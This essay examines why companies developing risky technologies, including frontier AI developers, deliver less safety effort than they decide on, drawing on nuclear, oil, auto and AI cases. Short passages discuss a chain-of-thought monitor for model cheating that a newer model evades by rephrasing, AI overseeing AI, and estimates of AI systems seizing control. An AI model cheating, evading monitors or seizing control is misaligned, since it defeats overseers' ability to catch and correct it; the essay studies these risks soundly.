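# Why firms deliver less safety effort than they decide on: incentives, culture and responsibility in companies developing risky technologies

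## What is delivered safety effort, and where can it be lost?

Companies that build or run risky technologies, such as nuclear reactors, aircraft and advanced AI models, do safety work alongside their main business. A safety measure is any test, check, design change, staffing choice, training or procedure meant to lower the chance or size of harm. Delivered safety effort is the safety work that people actually carry out and that reaches the product or process. It can fall well short of what the company's leaders announced, paid for or ordered, even when they were sincere.

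Most research on this shortfall comes from older industries, and much of it was prompted by accidents. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that people knew the hazards well before disasters such as Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, but social, political and economic pressures kept them from acting. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, similarly judged that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. If they are right, better methods will not be enough unless somebody applies them.

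### Commitments, headcount and paperwork

A public commitment records what leaders intend, but when it is published, readers can't tell from the text whether the company will keep it. The nuclear industry met this problem early. In *Safety Culture* (1991), the International Atomic Energy Agency's expert advisory group predicted that everyone would respond to its description of good practice with "But this is what we do already". So the group added questions for self-examination and pointed to things an inspector can count, such as pending work orders and how long safety systems were out of action.

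Budgets and headcount are harder evidence, but they measure what a company puts into safety, not what it delivers. Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019), in *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, found that safety professionals concentrated on administrative, demonstrated and social safety work. *Smoke Screen Safety*, a blog post hostile to this scheme, explains the labels: administrative work sets and follows rules, demonstrated work proves safety to outsiders, and social work affirms that the organisation values safety. The professionals found it hard to get physical safety work done, which changes the workplace itself. Many could not say what a given task was for, and line managers' objectives took priority over their advice. An ethnography cannot show how common this is, but it does show how a company could double its safety function, the people and teams whose main job is safety,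 and deliver hardly any more safety effort than before.

Outsiders sometimes cannot even establish what a company's organisation chart looks like. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a dispute over whether OpenAI still has the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models. The Financial Times reported that the company disbanded the team in July 2026, and OpenAI replied that the team remains. Knowing which account is correct would not show how much testing anyone did before or after July.

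Written procedures come closest to showing delivered safety effort. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, describes evaluations before a model's release, a documented justification for accepting the remaining risk, and a plan for responding to incidents. Such a document does not show how many days the evaluators had or whether their findings changed the product. The IAEA group held that good practices fall short if staff apply them without thought or a sense of accountability.

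Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, separate "safety work", the activities an organisation carries out to manage safety, from the "safety of work", the actual prevention of injury. They argue that safety work is primarily a performance, though they don't conclude that it is useless, since a firm that could not convince outsiders of its safety might have to stop operating. Delivered safety effort falls between their two terms. It has to reach the product or process, so a report that nobody acts on adds little to it. But a measure can be fully implemented and still do no good because the idea behind it was wrong.

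### One decision on its way through a company

A frontier AI company trains AI models at or near the most capable level. Its research teams create the models, and its product teams turn them into services and sell them. Safety teams test the models for dangerous abilities and misbehaviour and build safeguards, while security teams guard the systems and models against theft. Executives decide what the company releases, and a board oversees the executives.

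Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), OpenAI's directors must consider only the company's mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also divides responsibility, into five levels by the count of ASIS, an association of security professionals, beginning with the supervisory board and the executives. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* describes a duty to assign oversight, ownership and monitoring of risk.

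Suppose the executives of an imaginary company of this kind sincerely decide that, before every release, staff must check the new model's chain of thought (the written reasoning it produces before its answer) for signs of cheating. Putting that decision into practice resembles implementing a new law, and the best checklist of the hazards comes from research on government. *But Will It Work* (Weaver, 2012) sets out where public programmes commonly go wrong between enactment and practice.

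Managers have to fit the order among their priorities, and in the imaginary company, a manager with six goals for the quarter ranks the check last. The order also does not specify how much reasoning staff should read, or what counts as cheating. Weaver notes that a proposal sometimes has to be vague to get through a cabinet at all, and that officials then lose time arguing over what it means, or bend it towards objectives they already had.

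The team doing the safety work then needs time and authority. Weaver observes that implementers rarely get the time, people or technology they need, partly because ministers and finance departments doubt their requests. A firm might give two engineers three weeks for safety work without telling them whether a bad result can delay a launch. Not knowing this may matter more than how long they get. Kroll and colleagues count safety review without a veto among the signs that an AI firm's incentives favour release over caution.

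The engineers build a monitor, a program that reads the reasoning and flags suspicious passages. With three weeks to do it, they tune it to the kinds of cheating they remember from the previous model, and it works on those.

The product team must now store the model's reasoning in a format that the monitor can read, and wait two days for results before each launch. This is compliance overhead, the time and trouble that a safety measure imposes on people outside the team that introduced it. Weaver thinks weak incentives are probably the most important reason the targets of a policy fail to comply. Weaver's examples are drivers and buyers of washing machines, but a product team with a launch date is in much the same position, since the check gives it extra work and delays while bringing it little of the benefit.

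Finally, someone has to make sure that the monitor still works. Suppose that six months later a new model phrases its reasoning differently and the monitor flags nothing, which staff could mistake for good behavior. The IAEA group wanted regular reviews by competent people from outside the normal chain of command, and such a reviewer might well catch the problem. But this checking is getting harder, as Bengio and colleagues report that frontier developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety evaluations, so human staff may struggle to verify the oversight.

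Nobody in this story opposed the check. *Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment is organizationally hard*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes the general point about AI companies that sincere belief in the danger among leaders and top researchers is an important part of a highly reliable organisation, but "not the only prerequisite".

### How small losses multiply

After the executives decide, the check passes through five steps: priorities, time and authority, building, compliance, upkeep. Let each step pass on 80% of the effort that reaches it. The share that arrives is then

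0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33,

or about a third of what the executives intended, although every step did a tolerable job.

The 80% is an invented figure. The form of the calculation comes from Pressman and Wildavsky, two political scientists who used it to explain why US federal programmes so seldom succeed. Alexander (1989) fairly criticised it in *Improbable Implementation*, concluding that the result follows from the model's own assumptions, that its probabilities have no empirical basis, and that it fits only one special case of how organisations put decisions into practice.

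In practice, some steps lose more than others. Four steps that pass on 95% and one that passes on 40% also deliver about 33%, and a company in that position should repair only the one bad step. Losses tend to occur together, too. A tight deadline that cuts the engineers' time will also make the product team less willing to wait. Suppose every step passes on everything in half of a company's projects, and 60% in the other half, which are hurried. The average step still passes on 80%. Average delivery rises from about 33% to 54%, but the hurried projects deliver just 8%, and an executive who looks only at the average will miss them.

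People can also make a second attempt at each step. If that recovers 80% of what was lost, each step passes on 96% of the effort, and 82% arrives at the end. But a third of a safety measure may provide much less than a third of its benefit. For example, a monitor that runs on the wrong files catches nothing. The calculation shows only that a large shortfall can occur without a large failure at any step.

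### What leaders cannot see

Executives struggle to prevent all this by watching because of what economists call the principal-agent problem, in which one party (the agent) acts for another (the principal) who cannot fully observe the work. An executive can see whether a model shipped on Friday. It is much harder to see whether an engineer read four hundred transcripts with care or skimmed forty, because the result is a one-page report either way. The problem recurs at every level, since the board relies on executives, executives on managers, and managers on engineers.

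Safety effort can be lost even when the agent is neither lazy nor dishonest. Weaver collects scholars' portrayals of front-line officials, which include shirkers and people who substitute their own aims for the programme's, but also "saints" who do their best in bad conditions and well-meaning staff held back by rules and red tape. These can all look alike to senior managers, because in each case the work was not done. Closer supervision may get a shirker to do the work, but it adds paperwork for an engineer already burdened by red tape.

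Nobody can watch everyone, so much depends on what staff do unwatched, and therefore on safety culture, the shared beliefs and habits that shape how an organisation treats risk. The IAEA's advisers introduced the term in 1986, in their report on Chernobyl. Under their stricter definition, an organisation has a safety culture only if safety issues get, as an overriding priority, "the attention warranted by their significance". Under the looser definition, every organisation has a safety culture, though it may be a bad one.

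Safety climate is a narrower concept. It is what staff perceive will be rewarded, and what will get them into trouble, when safety and output conflict. *The Relationship Between Safety Climate and Performance in Intensive Care Units* traces the term to Zohar's 1980 study of Israeli manufacturing. Researchers usually measure safety climate by survey. *Safety Doesn’t Happen by Accident* explains that employees who see productivity take priority put safety second themselves. The company's written policy may still rank safety first.

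Culture and climate can make people willing to speak up or stop work, but they do not give them the power to keep it stopped. Kroll and colleagues warn against treating culture as an operating system a company can install, and they note that a junior operator's objection counts only if the organisation has already decided to accept a short-term loss.

### Active errors and latent conditions

When something goes wrong, attention goes to whoever last handled the system. Reason (2000), an article for doctors titled *Human error*, corrects for this by distinguishing active errors from latent conditions. Active errors, which the article calls "active failures", are slips, mistakes and violations by people in direct contact with the system, and their effects are usually short-lived. Latent conditions come from earlier decisions by designers, builders, procedure writers and top managers, and can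 lie dormant for years. Some create trouble in the workplace, such as time pressure, understaffing or fatigue. Others leave lasting weaknesses in the defences, such as alarms that staff don't trust or procedures they can't follow.

Reason pictures the defences as slices of Swiss cheese whose holes open, close and move. Harm gets through when the holes in many slices line up. Much undelivered safety effort is a latent condition. The neglected monitor in the imaginary company, for example, hurts nobody by itself but leaves a hole. Reason points out that staff can find and fix latent conditions before an accident, whereas the exact form of an active error is often hard to foresee.

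Kroll and colleagues object that the Swiss cheese model treats failures as random, when the structure of an organisation produces them. This objection is stronger against the image of the cheese than against Reason's account of latent conditions, in which a single decision to cut staff could open holes in several slices at once. Kroll and colleagues also disagree with Reason about the operators' role at Chernobyl. Reason writes that the operators violated procedures and switched off successive safety systems. Kroll and colleagues report that the operators insisted they had followed procedures, and emphasise that a safety test was delayed many hours into the night so that nearby factories could meet their end-of-quarter quotas. But they all look for causes that arose well before the last hours, at levels of authority well above the control room.

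### Measuring an accident that did not happen

Leaders have no obvious way to measure how much safety effort was delivered. Reason borrows the phrase "a dynamic non-event" to describe reliability, because people maintain it through constant small adjustments and success rarely draws attention. Less visible work also gets less credit. Weaver remarks that decision makers get credit for the actions they take but not for the implementation problems they avoid.

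A clean record is also weaker evidence of good protection than it seems. Suppose a company has released ten models without a serious accident. If each release had carried an independent 26% chance of one, the company would still have had about a one-in-twenty chance of a clean record (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). For rare disasters, which matter most, a company might need decades of its own accident data to distinguish good protection from luck.

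Near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, ought to fill the gap. Reason calls them "free lessons", but people often draw the wrong lesson from them. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, argue that managers count a lucky escape as a success and feel safer afterwards. Schneier (2015), in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, quotes later work by Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, which found that people who see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur then underestimate the danger and take greater risks.

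Rae and Provan argue that safety itself is extremely difficult to measure, so organisations rely instead on evidence of safety work, such as courses held, forms signed and reviews completed. The IAEA's indicators are better because they include repair backlogs and safety systems out of service, which reflect the plant's condition. For an AI company, the equivalents might be the number of days evaluators had with the final model, the share of their findings that led to a change, and the number of hours a monitor was down. Even these indicators can mislead, because a backlog also shrinks when staff stop reporting faults.

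## Why would a firm skip a safety measure that costs little?

Firms sometimes skip safety measures that cost little compared with the harm they might prevent, which is harder to explain than turning down a measure that would double their costs. Economists, management researchers and people who work in AI companies have offered at least five explanations, which call for different remedies. For example, making firms pay for the harm they cause does little to bring about a fix that everyone wants but no one has been assigned to make.

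### Harm that falls on other people

Suppose a $10m measure would cut the chance of a $100bn disaster by 0.1 percentage points. Its expected benefit to society is

0.001 × $100bn = $100m,

or ten times its cost. But if the firm can pay at most $5bn, it can ignore the other $95bn of damage, which its victims will never recover. To the firm, the measure is worth only

0.001 × $5bn = $5m,

which is half of what it costs. Owners who care only about money will skip it.

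Economists call a firm judgment-proof when it cannot pay for all the harm it might cause. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) works out the consequences. Let x be what a firm spends on care, p(x) the chance of an accident given x, and L the size of the harm. Society does best when x + p(x)L is as small as possible. A risk-neutral firm with assets y, smaller than L, instead minimises x + p(x)y. It therefore spends too little on care, or nothing if its assets are small enough. It may also enter a dangerous business that it should have stayed out of.

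The $5m figure assumes strict liability, under which a firm pays for any accident it causes, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, a firm that took proper care pays nothing. Suppose the chance of the disaster is 1% without the measure. Under strict liability, the measure reduces the firm's expected loss from $50m to $45m. Under negligence, if the courts treat the measure as part of proper care, it reduces that loss from $50m to zero, so the firm will spend $10m on it. This is why Shavell finds the problem less pronounced under negligence. But the model assumes that courts set the standard of care at the right level, which is hard to do for a new technology.

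Insurance could also close the gap, but firms with few assets have little reason to buy it. If a firm with $30,000 in assets insures itself against a $100,000 liability, 70 percent of its premium covers losses it would never have had to pay. So a government may have to make insurance compulsory, as Texas did for oil and gas drillers in 2001. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, found that the requirement substantially improved small firms' environmental record. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), a summary of the study, small drillers' violations of water protection rules fell noticeably while large drillers' barely changed. Some of the improvement came from small firms drilling less, and the drillers with the worst records left the market.

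There is similar evidence from pollution. In *United States v. Bestfoods*, the US Supreme Court narrowed the circumstances in which a parent company must pay to clean up after an insolvent subsidiary. Courts in some regions already applied a narrow rule, so the decision mainly changed the law elsewhere. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) compared plants in the two sets of regions. Over the next five years, toxic ground pollution from plants whose parents had gained protection rose by 5–9% relative to the other plants. The plants with newly protected parents also made 15–17% fewer pollution-reducing changes to their production processes, with no measurable change in output or employment. The effect was strongest in the less solvent subsidiaries, as the theory predicts.

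Yet Akey and Appel found no change in another common way of reducing pollution, improvements to operating practices such as record keeping. These probably cost less than modifying equipment, and if so, the firms cut back on expensive measures and kept the cheap ones. Capped liability should have a similar effect on the firm in the example. It makes the firm undervalue safety by a factor of 20, so the firm values the measure at $5m and would refuse to pay $10m for it but should pay $100,000. Capped liability can therefore explain why the firm skips a measure whose value to society is ten times its cost, but not one whose value is a thousand times its cost.

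Large firms can also escape liability when they have enough money to pay. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish the firm that cannot pay from the "disappearing defendant", which nobody brings to court. If a firm could pay the full $100bn but expected only a 5% chance that its victims would trace the harm to it and win, it would again value the measure at $5m. The Texas results give no reason to expect insurance to help much here, since such a firm expects to avoid paying by escaping blame rather than by going bankrupt.

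### Ten minutes a week for 200 people

A safety measure may seem to take little effort because the people who propose it count only their own time. Suppose an engineer spends 80 hours building a check that then takes each of 200 colleagues ten minutes a week. Together, the colleagues spend about 33 hours on it every week, or about 1,700 hours every year. That is roughly one full-time job, though no budget lists it as one, and more than 20 times the hours the engineer spent building the check.

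Even so, at $100 an hour the check costs the firm about $170,000 a year, which may be trivial compared with the harm. So a measure can still be worthwhile for the firm as a whole despite its overhead. But the extra work is spread over 200 people who gain little from the check, and some of them can refuse to do it or let it lapse. Counting only hours also understates the cost when a check interrupts other work or delays a launch.

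Winning these people over also takes time. Rohin Shah, who leads work on the safety of highly capable AI at Google DeepMind, asks how much time safety staff should spend on networking and building influence "to help land mitigations in production", that is, to get safeguards into the systems the company runs.

However, the overhead need not fall evenly. *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?* (Gooen, 2026) argues that AI developers might get much or most of the safety benefit by reserving burdensome precautions for the fewer than 1% of tasks that carry catastrophic risk. If only two of the 200 colleagues did dangerous work, the check would take about 17 hours a year instead of 1,700. But the firm would first have to identify those two, and notice when their jobs changed.

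### What a few determined staff could do

In *Ten people on the inside* (January 2025), the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris imagined an AI company that is in a rush and does little beyond talking about the danger of AI systems acting against their developers' intentions. Ten of its employees take that danger seriously. They have some freedom, because staff can take on projects without much permission, but they have little influence within the company. The best they can do is make it easier for the company to let them keep working than to fire them.

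Shlegeris concluded that the group's measures could use only a little of the company's computing power, perhaps 3%. They would also have to require very little effort to comply with, because the company would reverse anything that made someone else's work harder. The group could still build complicated things as long as the complexity stayed inside its own team. Shlegeris thought ten thoughtful people could substantially reduce the risk under these constraints.

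Commenters on *Ten people on the inside* disagreed about whether such measures exist. Shah said that there are "approximately zero useful things" that leave everyone else's workflow untouched, and that Shlegeris was probably underestimating how complex production systems are and how many constraints companies work under. Another commenter agreed, saying that engineers move on once a system only just works, and that anyone who wants to change it must offer a benefit that makes up for the risk of breaking it. A defender of the post replied that Shah was generalising from Google, whose production systems are more complicated than most.

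Shah allowed one exception, which was that the ten could monitor the company's internal use of AI after the event. This would make some workflows harder, but probably not by much, and they could combine it with analyses that the company wanted for its own reasons. Given this concession, the two sides disagree mainly about how much inconvenience a company will tolerate. Neither had counted how many measures survive, so both were arguing from experience. Shah's experience of implementing safety work is direct but comes from one very large company. He still held his view in December 2025, when he told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that implementing safety work within a frontier company's competing constraints was a bigger challenge than working out what work to do.

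The participants also disagreed about the 3%. One of them noted that ten people are 1% of about 1,000 researchers, so the natural guess would be 1% of the computing power. This person had persuaded Shlegeris to go higher, because some requests would be so obviously reasonable, or useful for so many purposes, that the ten could get more than their share. Shah guessed lower, perhaps 0.3%, because the team would not be doing the kind of research that needs the most computing power. Shah also thought the company would presumably value the team's work less than other researchers' work, since otherwise those researchers would already be doing it.

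Another participant thought that 3% would probably exceed the 20% that OpenAI had once promised to a safety team. This is plausible because OpenAI's 20% referred to the computing power it had secured by the date of the promise, spread over four years, while the 3% is a share of everything a company has now. Ten in 1,000 may also be close to the real proportion. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, made a rough estimate of staffing at the AI companies and likened their investment in safety roles to "a rounding error".

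But Shah did not think the argument over computing power mattered much, since a safety team could do useful work with 0.3% of it. If that is right, a company could give the team ten times the resources and still adopt few of its measures, because the team lacks other people's cooperation.

### Time for prevention

*Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman 2001) takes its title from a remark by an engineer at a car company. It draws on more than a dozen case studies of firms that tried to improve how they worked, and examines why so few succeeded with methods that were known to be good. The article is mostly about productivity and maintenance, but its reasoning also applies to safety measures, which likewise take time now and bring benefits later.

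A team's output depends on how many hours it works and on its capability, meaning how much it produces per hour. Training, maintenance and better methods build capability slowly. Without them, capability declines as machines age and procedures go out of date.

When a team is behind target, its managers can press people to work more hours, which raises output at once, or have them spend time on improving capability. Repenning and Sterman call the first response the Work Harder loop and the second the Work Smarter loop. Improving capability raises output for longer, but the gain takes a few months to arrive for simple machinery and sometimes several years for product development. Both are balancing loops, in which a gap between target and output prompts a response that narrows the gap.

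The two responses compete for the same hours, which creates a reinforcing cycle called the Reinvestment loop. A team that improves gets closer to its targets, so it has more time to improve further. If a team falls behind, it gives up improvement time to catch up, which reduces its capability and puts it further behind.

In principle, then, it could help a firm as often as it hurts, but it usually hurts because of the Shortcuts loop. Skipping maintenance frees up hours immediately, while capability declines gradually. As an invented example, suppose a team works 40 hours a week, spends five of them on maintenance, and makes ten units an hour in the other 35, for a total of 350. If it skips maintenance, it makes 400. If capability then falls by 1% a week, output stays above 350 for 13 weeks before dropping below it, so for three months anyone looking at output would think the decision was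 a good one.

By then the team is in what is called the capability trap: it needs its shortcuts just to keep up, and restoring the upkeep would make output fall again before it recovered. A safety measure introduced at this point is one more demand on people with no time to spare.

What managers see tends to mislead them. In an example from the article, a manager needs six more hours of productive work per person each week and applies pressure. People find two hours by cutting breaks and web browsing, and four by cutting training and improvement work. The manager attributes all six to extra effort, three times the true figure, and concludes that the staff had been slacking. When capability later declines, the manager applies more pressure. Staff hide their shortcuts, and managers who discover them trust the staff even less. Repenning and Sterman call this a self-confirming attribution error.

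One firm in the study spent millions on a new process for developing products. Its managers blamed the poor results on undisciplined engineers with a "Wild West culture". The engineers said they had never had time to take the courses, and the process could double a person's workload. One called it a good process and hoped to work "someday" on a project that used it. Here the trap and compliance overhead are hard to tell apart, because the process took extra time that people who were already behind didn't have.

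At BP's oil refinery in Lima, Ohio, for example, a team stopped the plant from burning off butane, which cut pollution and saved $1.5m a year. The work took two weeks and cost $5,000, so it paid for itself in little more than a day. Some of the team had known about the waste, and how to fix it, for eight years. Repenning and Sterman attribute the delay to a belief among staff that they had no time or resources for improvement and that such problems were outside their control. Neither ignorance nor capped liability can explain it, because some of the team knew the remedy and BP itself was losing the money.

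The change at Lima was a training programme, begun in 1994, built around a game in which staff ran a simulated plant and saw what cutting maintenance did to it. Maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months, as they do in the model when a firm is getting out of the trap, and managers who had played the game were ready for this. The game came from the chemicals company Du Pont, which had been spending 10–30% more on maintenance per dollar of plant value than the industry leaders and getting less for it. Direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20% at Du Pont plants that adopted the programme, but rose by 7% at 23 comparable plants that did not.

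This is good evidence that firms leave profitable prevention undone, but weaker evidence that all four loops are the reason. The Du Pont comparison was not a randomised trial, so plants with better managers may have been quicker to adopt the programme. Repenning and Sterman's companion study, *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement*, builds the model from one firm's attempt to improve two of its processes, so the theory began as an explanation of what the researchers had already seen. *The Capability Trap*, a later conference paper, extends the theory to a fatal bridge collapse in Minneapolis and to the whole US health care system. Because the theory was applied to these cases after the fact, it needs testing on cases where it could fail.

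### Jobs that belong to nobody

Another possible explanation for the eight years at Lima is simpler: everyone concerned knew about the butane and wanted it fixed, but each assumed that fixing it was someone else's job. Low cost may even make this more likely, because a two-week repair can easily go without the budget and responsible manager that a $10m project gets.

A firm can also skip a worthwhile fix because the benefits are divided among departments. Suppose a $5,000 fix would save each of five departments $3,000. It would save the company $15,000, three times its cost, but any department that paid for it alone would lose $2,000. Getting the fix made therefore requires someone who is in charge of all five departments or can collect the money from them.

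Repenning and Sterman describe a company that ran into this problem when it tried to build a library of reusable designs and software. Engineers who skipped documenting a design finished sooner, which helped their own projects, but colleagues who might have used the design on later projects were worse off. Safety documentation is much the same, since the person who writes up a hazard is often not the one who will encounter it next.

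Taking ownership of a safety measure is harder in a large organisation because the person willing to act may not know whom to ask. One participant in the discussion of *Ten people on the inside* worried that a company might deliberately stop information from passing between its teams. Safety staff would then be unable to audit risky work themselves and would need someone in every team to do it for them. Shah answered that information flows poorly by default in any fast-moving organisation of more than 1,000 people, without anyone blocking it, and that companies that try to fix this only make it less bad. He admitted that he might again be generalising too much from Google, but was willing to bet that most staff at Anthropic and OpenAI with an opinion on the matter would agree. When he said that almost everything useful disturbs other people, having to chase them for information was one of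 the burdens he had in mind.

Making someone responsible for a problem like the butane can get it solved, but if that person lacks time or authority, the company only gains someone to blame. At Lima, an equipment specialist, a training supervisor and an engineer started the programme, and dozens of teams then took on particular problems. The teams got responsibility, time and a reason to believe they could succeed together, so we cannot tell from this case which mattered most.

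### Measures chosen to satisfy somebody

So far we have assumed that the firm wants to reduce risk, though not strongly enough. But a firm may adopt safety measures mainly to satisfy regulators, critics or its own staff, and then it has no particular reason to choose the ones that reduce risk most. In the discussion of *Ten people on the inside*, a former OpenAI employee wrote that many of the policies safety advocates had pushed for, including some of the commenter's own, were "mostly kayfabe", a wrestling term for a staged performance that everyone treats as real. The commenter thought the policies were valuable as costly signals, not for their direct effects.

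Shlegeris's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* (Redwood Research, 2026) addresses this problem. Its model assumes that safety measures make an AI system less useful to its developer, and that the developer will give up only so much usefulness. That limit is the developer's "safety budget", which can include money, delay or a decision not to release a system at all. Within this budget, the developer picks the measures that add the most safety for the usefulness lost. People who want more safety can invent measures that reduce usefulness less, or persuade the developer to accept a larger loss.

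Shlegeris thinks the idea works well in two situations. In one, the developer shares the safety advocate's beliefs and values but feels compelled to move fast, perhaps because it thinks a rival a year behind would do great damage by catching up. In the other, the developer cares less about the risk, but people who understand it have bargaining power. Valuable employees might threaten to quit, and the company might concede changes up to some total burden. If the employees choose the changes, they will pick those that do the most good within that limit, and since they work there, they can check that the company follows through.

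The trade-off model is misleading when the pressure for safety comes from people whose beliefs or priorities differ from the company's. Suppose a company will spend $4m on safety. One measure costs $2m and cuts the chance of a disaster by 0.3 percentage points, but outsiders cannot verify it. Another costs $4m and cuts the chance by 0.05 points, but is easy to describe in a press release. Under the model, the company should buy the $2m measure first. If its aim is to quiet its critics, it will buy the $4m one, and it may spend any increase in its budget on something equally visible. Neither a lower price nor a bigger budget would lead it to adopt the more effective measure.

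Each kind of outsider distorts the choice in a different way. Outside risk assessors must concentrate on what they can justify to their own audience, so the company does too. Lawmakers have to name measures in advance, favour those that somebody can verify, and contend with company lobbyists who want to change the text. Shlegeris therefore suggests judging a proposal by its political feasibility, which depends on its cost to the company, how easily people can understand and verify it, and which groups happen to like it. The other option is to make companies more anxious to reduce risk, or to seem to, and then try to steer them away from "safety theater".

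A legal limit on the risk itself might avoid these distortions, since a company would look for the cheapest way to get below it. Shlegeris does not expect this to work for advanced AI. He thinks companies will run something like a 10% or 20% risk per year of AI systems seizing control, and that regulators who believed this would do far more than set a limit. So if an assessment puts a company below the limit, he will almost certainly conclude that the assessment was wrong.

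Outside pressure sometimes improves safety itself, not just the appearance of it. The Texas drillers cleaned up or closed down because of a legal requirement and insurers who wanted to avoid paying claims. Those insurers set premiums partly by each driller's safety record, so good publicity was not enough to satisfy them. As Shavell explained in 1986, insurance improves care when insurers can easily observe it, as with an installed safety device, and can weaken care when they cannot, as with the quality of operators' training. Much of the safety work in an AI company is closer to operator training, which is hard for insurers to observe.

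Shlegeris still thinks it reasonably likely that a few employees carrying out measures that require little from their companies will be an important source of safety. But he is less keen on relying on them than he was in January 2025, and more interested in pushing companies to make bigger sacrifices.

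## What happened when cheap safety measures were left undone?

If firms already took every safety measure they could easily afford, inspections would prevent few injuries, and the changes inspectors ordered would hurt the business. Researchers could test this in California because from 1996 to 2006 the state's workplace safety regulator, Cal/OSHA, randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect.

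### Random inspections in California

Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 workplaces inspected at random with 409 similar ones that the regulator had not chosen. Random choice matters because inspectors often visit a workplace just after an accident. Inspections can then look harmful because such workplaces tend to be dangerous anyway, or useful because their injury rates tend to fall back after a bad year.

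The study used claims on workers' compensation, the insurance that pays for injuries at work, instead of the injury logs that firms must keep for the regulator. In House subcommittee testimony with the same title, Levine (2012) explained that inspectors often make firms keep fuller logs, so recorded injuries can rise when real ones don't.

The inspected firms had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs than the other firms. Both estimates are imprecise, and the true effects could be as small as about 2% and 8%. The improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period studied.

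There was no sign that the inspections damaged the firms' business. Employment at the inspected firms was 2.7% higher, payroll 0.5% higher and sales 0.2% higher, though none of these differences was statistically significant. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms had closed, compared with 5.6% of the others. The sales estimate is too imprecise to rule out a loss of up to 8.4%, but the employment and payroll estimates make serious harm unlikely.

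The researchers did not measure what the firms spent on safety. Levine's figures imply an average payroll of roughly $2.3m a year, so a $20,000 repair would be less than 1% of payroll, far too little to show up in the results. The study therefore shows that the firms could afford the improvements, but not that the improvements paid for themselves. Levine thought they did, and estimated that each inspection saved employers and their insurers $98,000 to $197,000 over five years. Only about $33,000 of this is compensation costs. The rest is based on an insurer's survey in which executives estimated the indirect costs of injuries, such as lost production.

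Levine called the study a randomised controlled trial, but the U.S. Department of Labor disagreed in a review and rated its evidence "moderate", because the researchers had chosen the comparison firms themselves. They did not have the list from which the regulator drew its names, so they matched firms by industry, region and size. The objection is fair, though the two groups had similar injury trends before the inspections. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) later studied a federal programme that allocated some inspections at random, and found 9% fewer serious injuries over the next five years.

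We can't learn much about rare disasters from any of this. Following 409 workplaces for five years gives about 2,000 workplace-years. If each workplace had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster every year, we would expect 0.2 disasters across the whole group, too few to tell whether inspections had halved or doubled the risk. A measure that prevents falls may also do nothing to prevent an explosion.

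The researchers also did not find out why the firms had not acted sooner. The injury figures would look the same whether an inspector ordered a repair, told managers something they did not know, or just reminded them about safety. To choose between the explanations in the previous section, we need cases where someone later reconstructed the decisions.

### General Motors' ignition switch

In 2002 General Motors (GM) began selling a small car, the Saturn Ion, whose ignition key turned too easily. A bump from the driver's knee could switch off the engine, power steering, power brakes and airbags while the car was moving. GM put the same switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other models, and did not start recalling the cars until February 2014. By September 2015 the company had acknowledged 15 deaths, and its compensation programme eventually paid claims for 124 deaths.

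GM had two cheap remedies for the shutoffs. One was a switch with a stronger spring and a longer plunger, which took more force to turn. The Truth About Cars' *Too Big To Fail, Too Confused To Operate* (2014), an analysis of GM's engineering documents, put its cost at 90 cents a part plus about $400,000 for tooling. That is about $2.2m for two million cars, roughly the number GM had recalled by March 2014. The other was to replace the slot in the head of the key with a hole, which would give a heavy key ring less leverage. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2015), in which GM admitted the facts of the case, this would have cost less than a dollar a car and significantly reduced the shutoffs.

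The engineer in charge of the switch had the first chance to act, when tests in 2001 and early 2002 showed that it turned more easily than GM's specification allowed. The engineer approved it anyway, to avoid delaying production or weakening its electrical performance. Anton Valukas, a lawyer GM had hired to find out why the recall took so long, told a Senate subcommittee that GM's investigators did not learn of this until 2013 (Valukas, 2014, *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas*).

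After drivers complained, GM opened an engineering inquiry in November 2004, the first of six in five years. *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014) describes how the engineers took their proposals to two committees, CPIT and VAPIR, for a decision. VAPIR included engineers from across the car's systems so that somebody would notice when a fault in one part affected another. A presentation to VAPIR in March 2005 listed two "Best Solutions", neither of which improved the switch. GM closed the inquiry that month without action, on the grounds that no fix was "an acceptable business case". In a second inquiry, engineers decided to change the key, then dropped the idea. The group responsible for cars already on the road also looked at the problem that summer and took it no further.

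The engineers all knew that the cars stalled, but they classed stalling as a convenience problem. MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) reports that they reasoned a driver could still wrestle the car to the side of the road. According to Valukas, the engineers investigating the Cobalt in 2004 and 2005 did not understand that the stall also disabled the airbags. Yet some GM employees had understood by 2001 that airbags would not work if the ignition was off.

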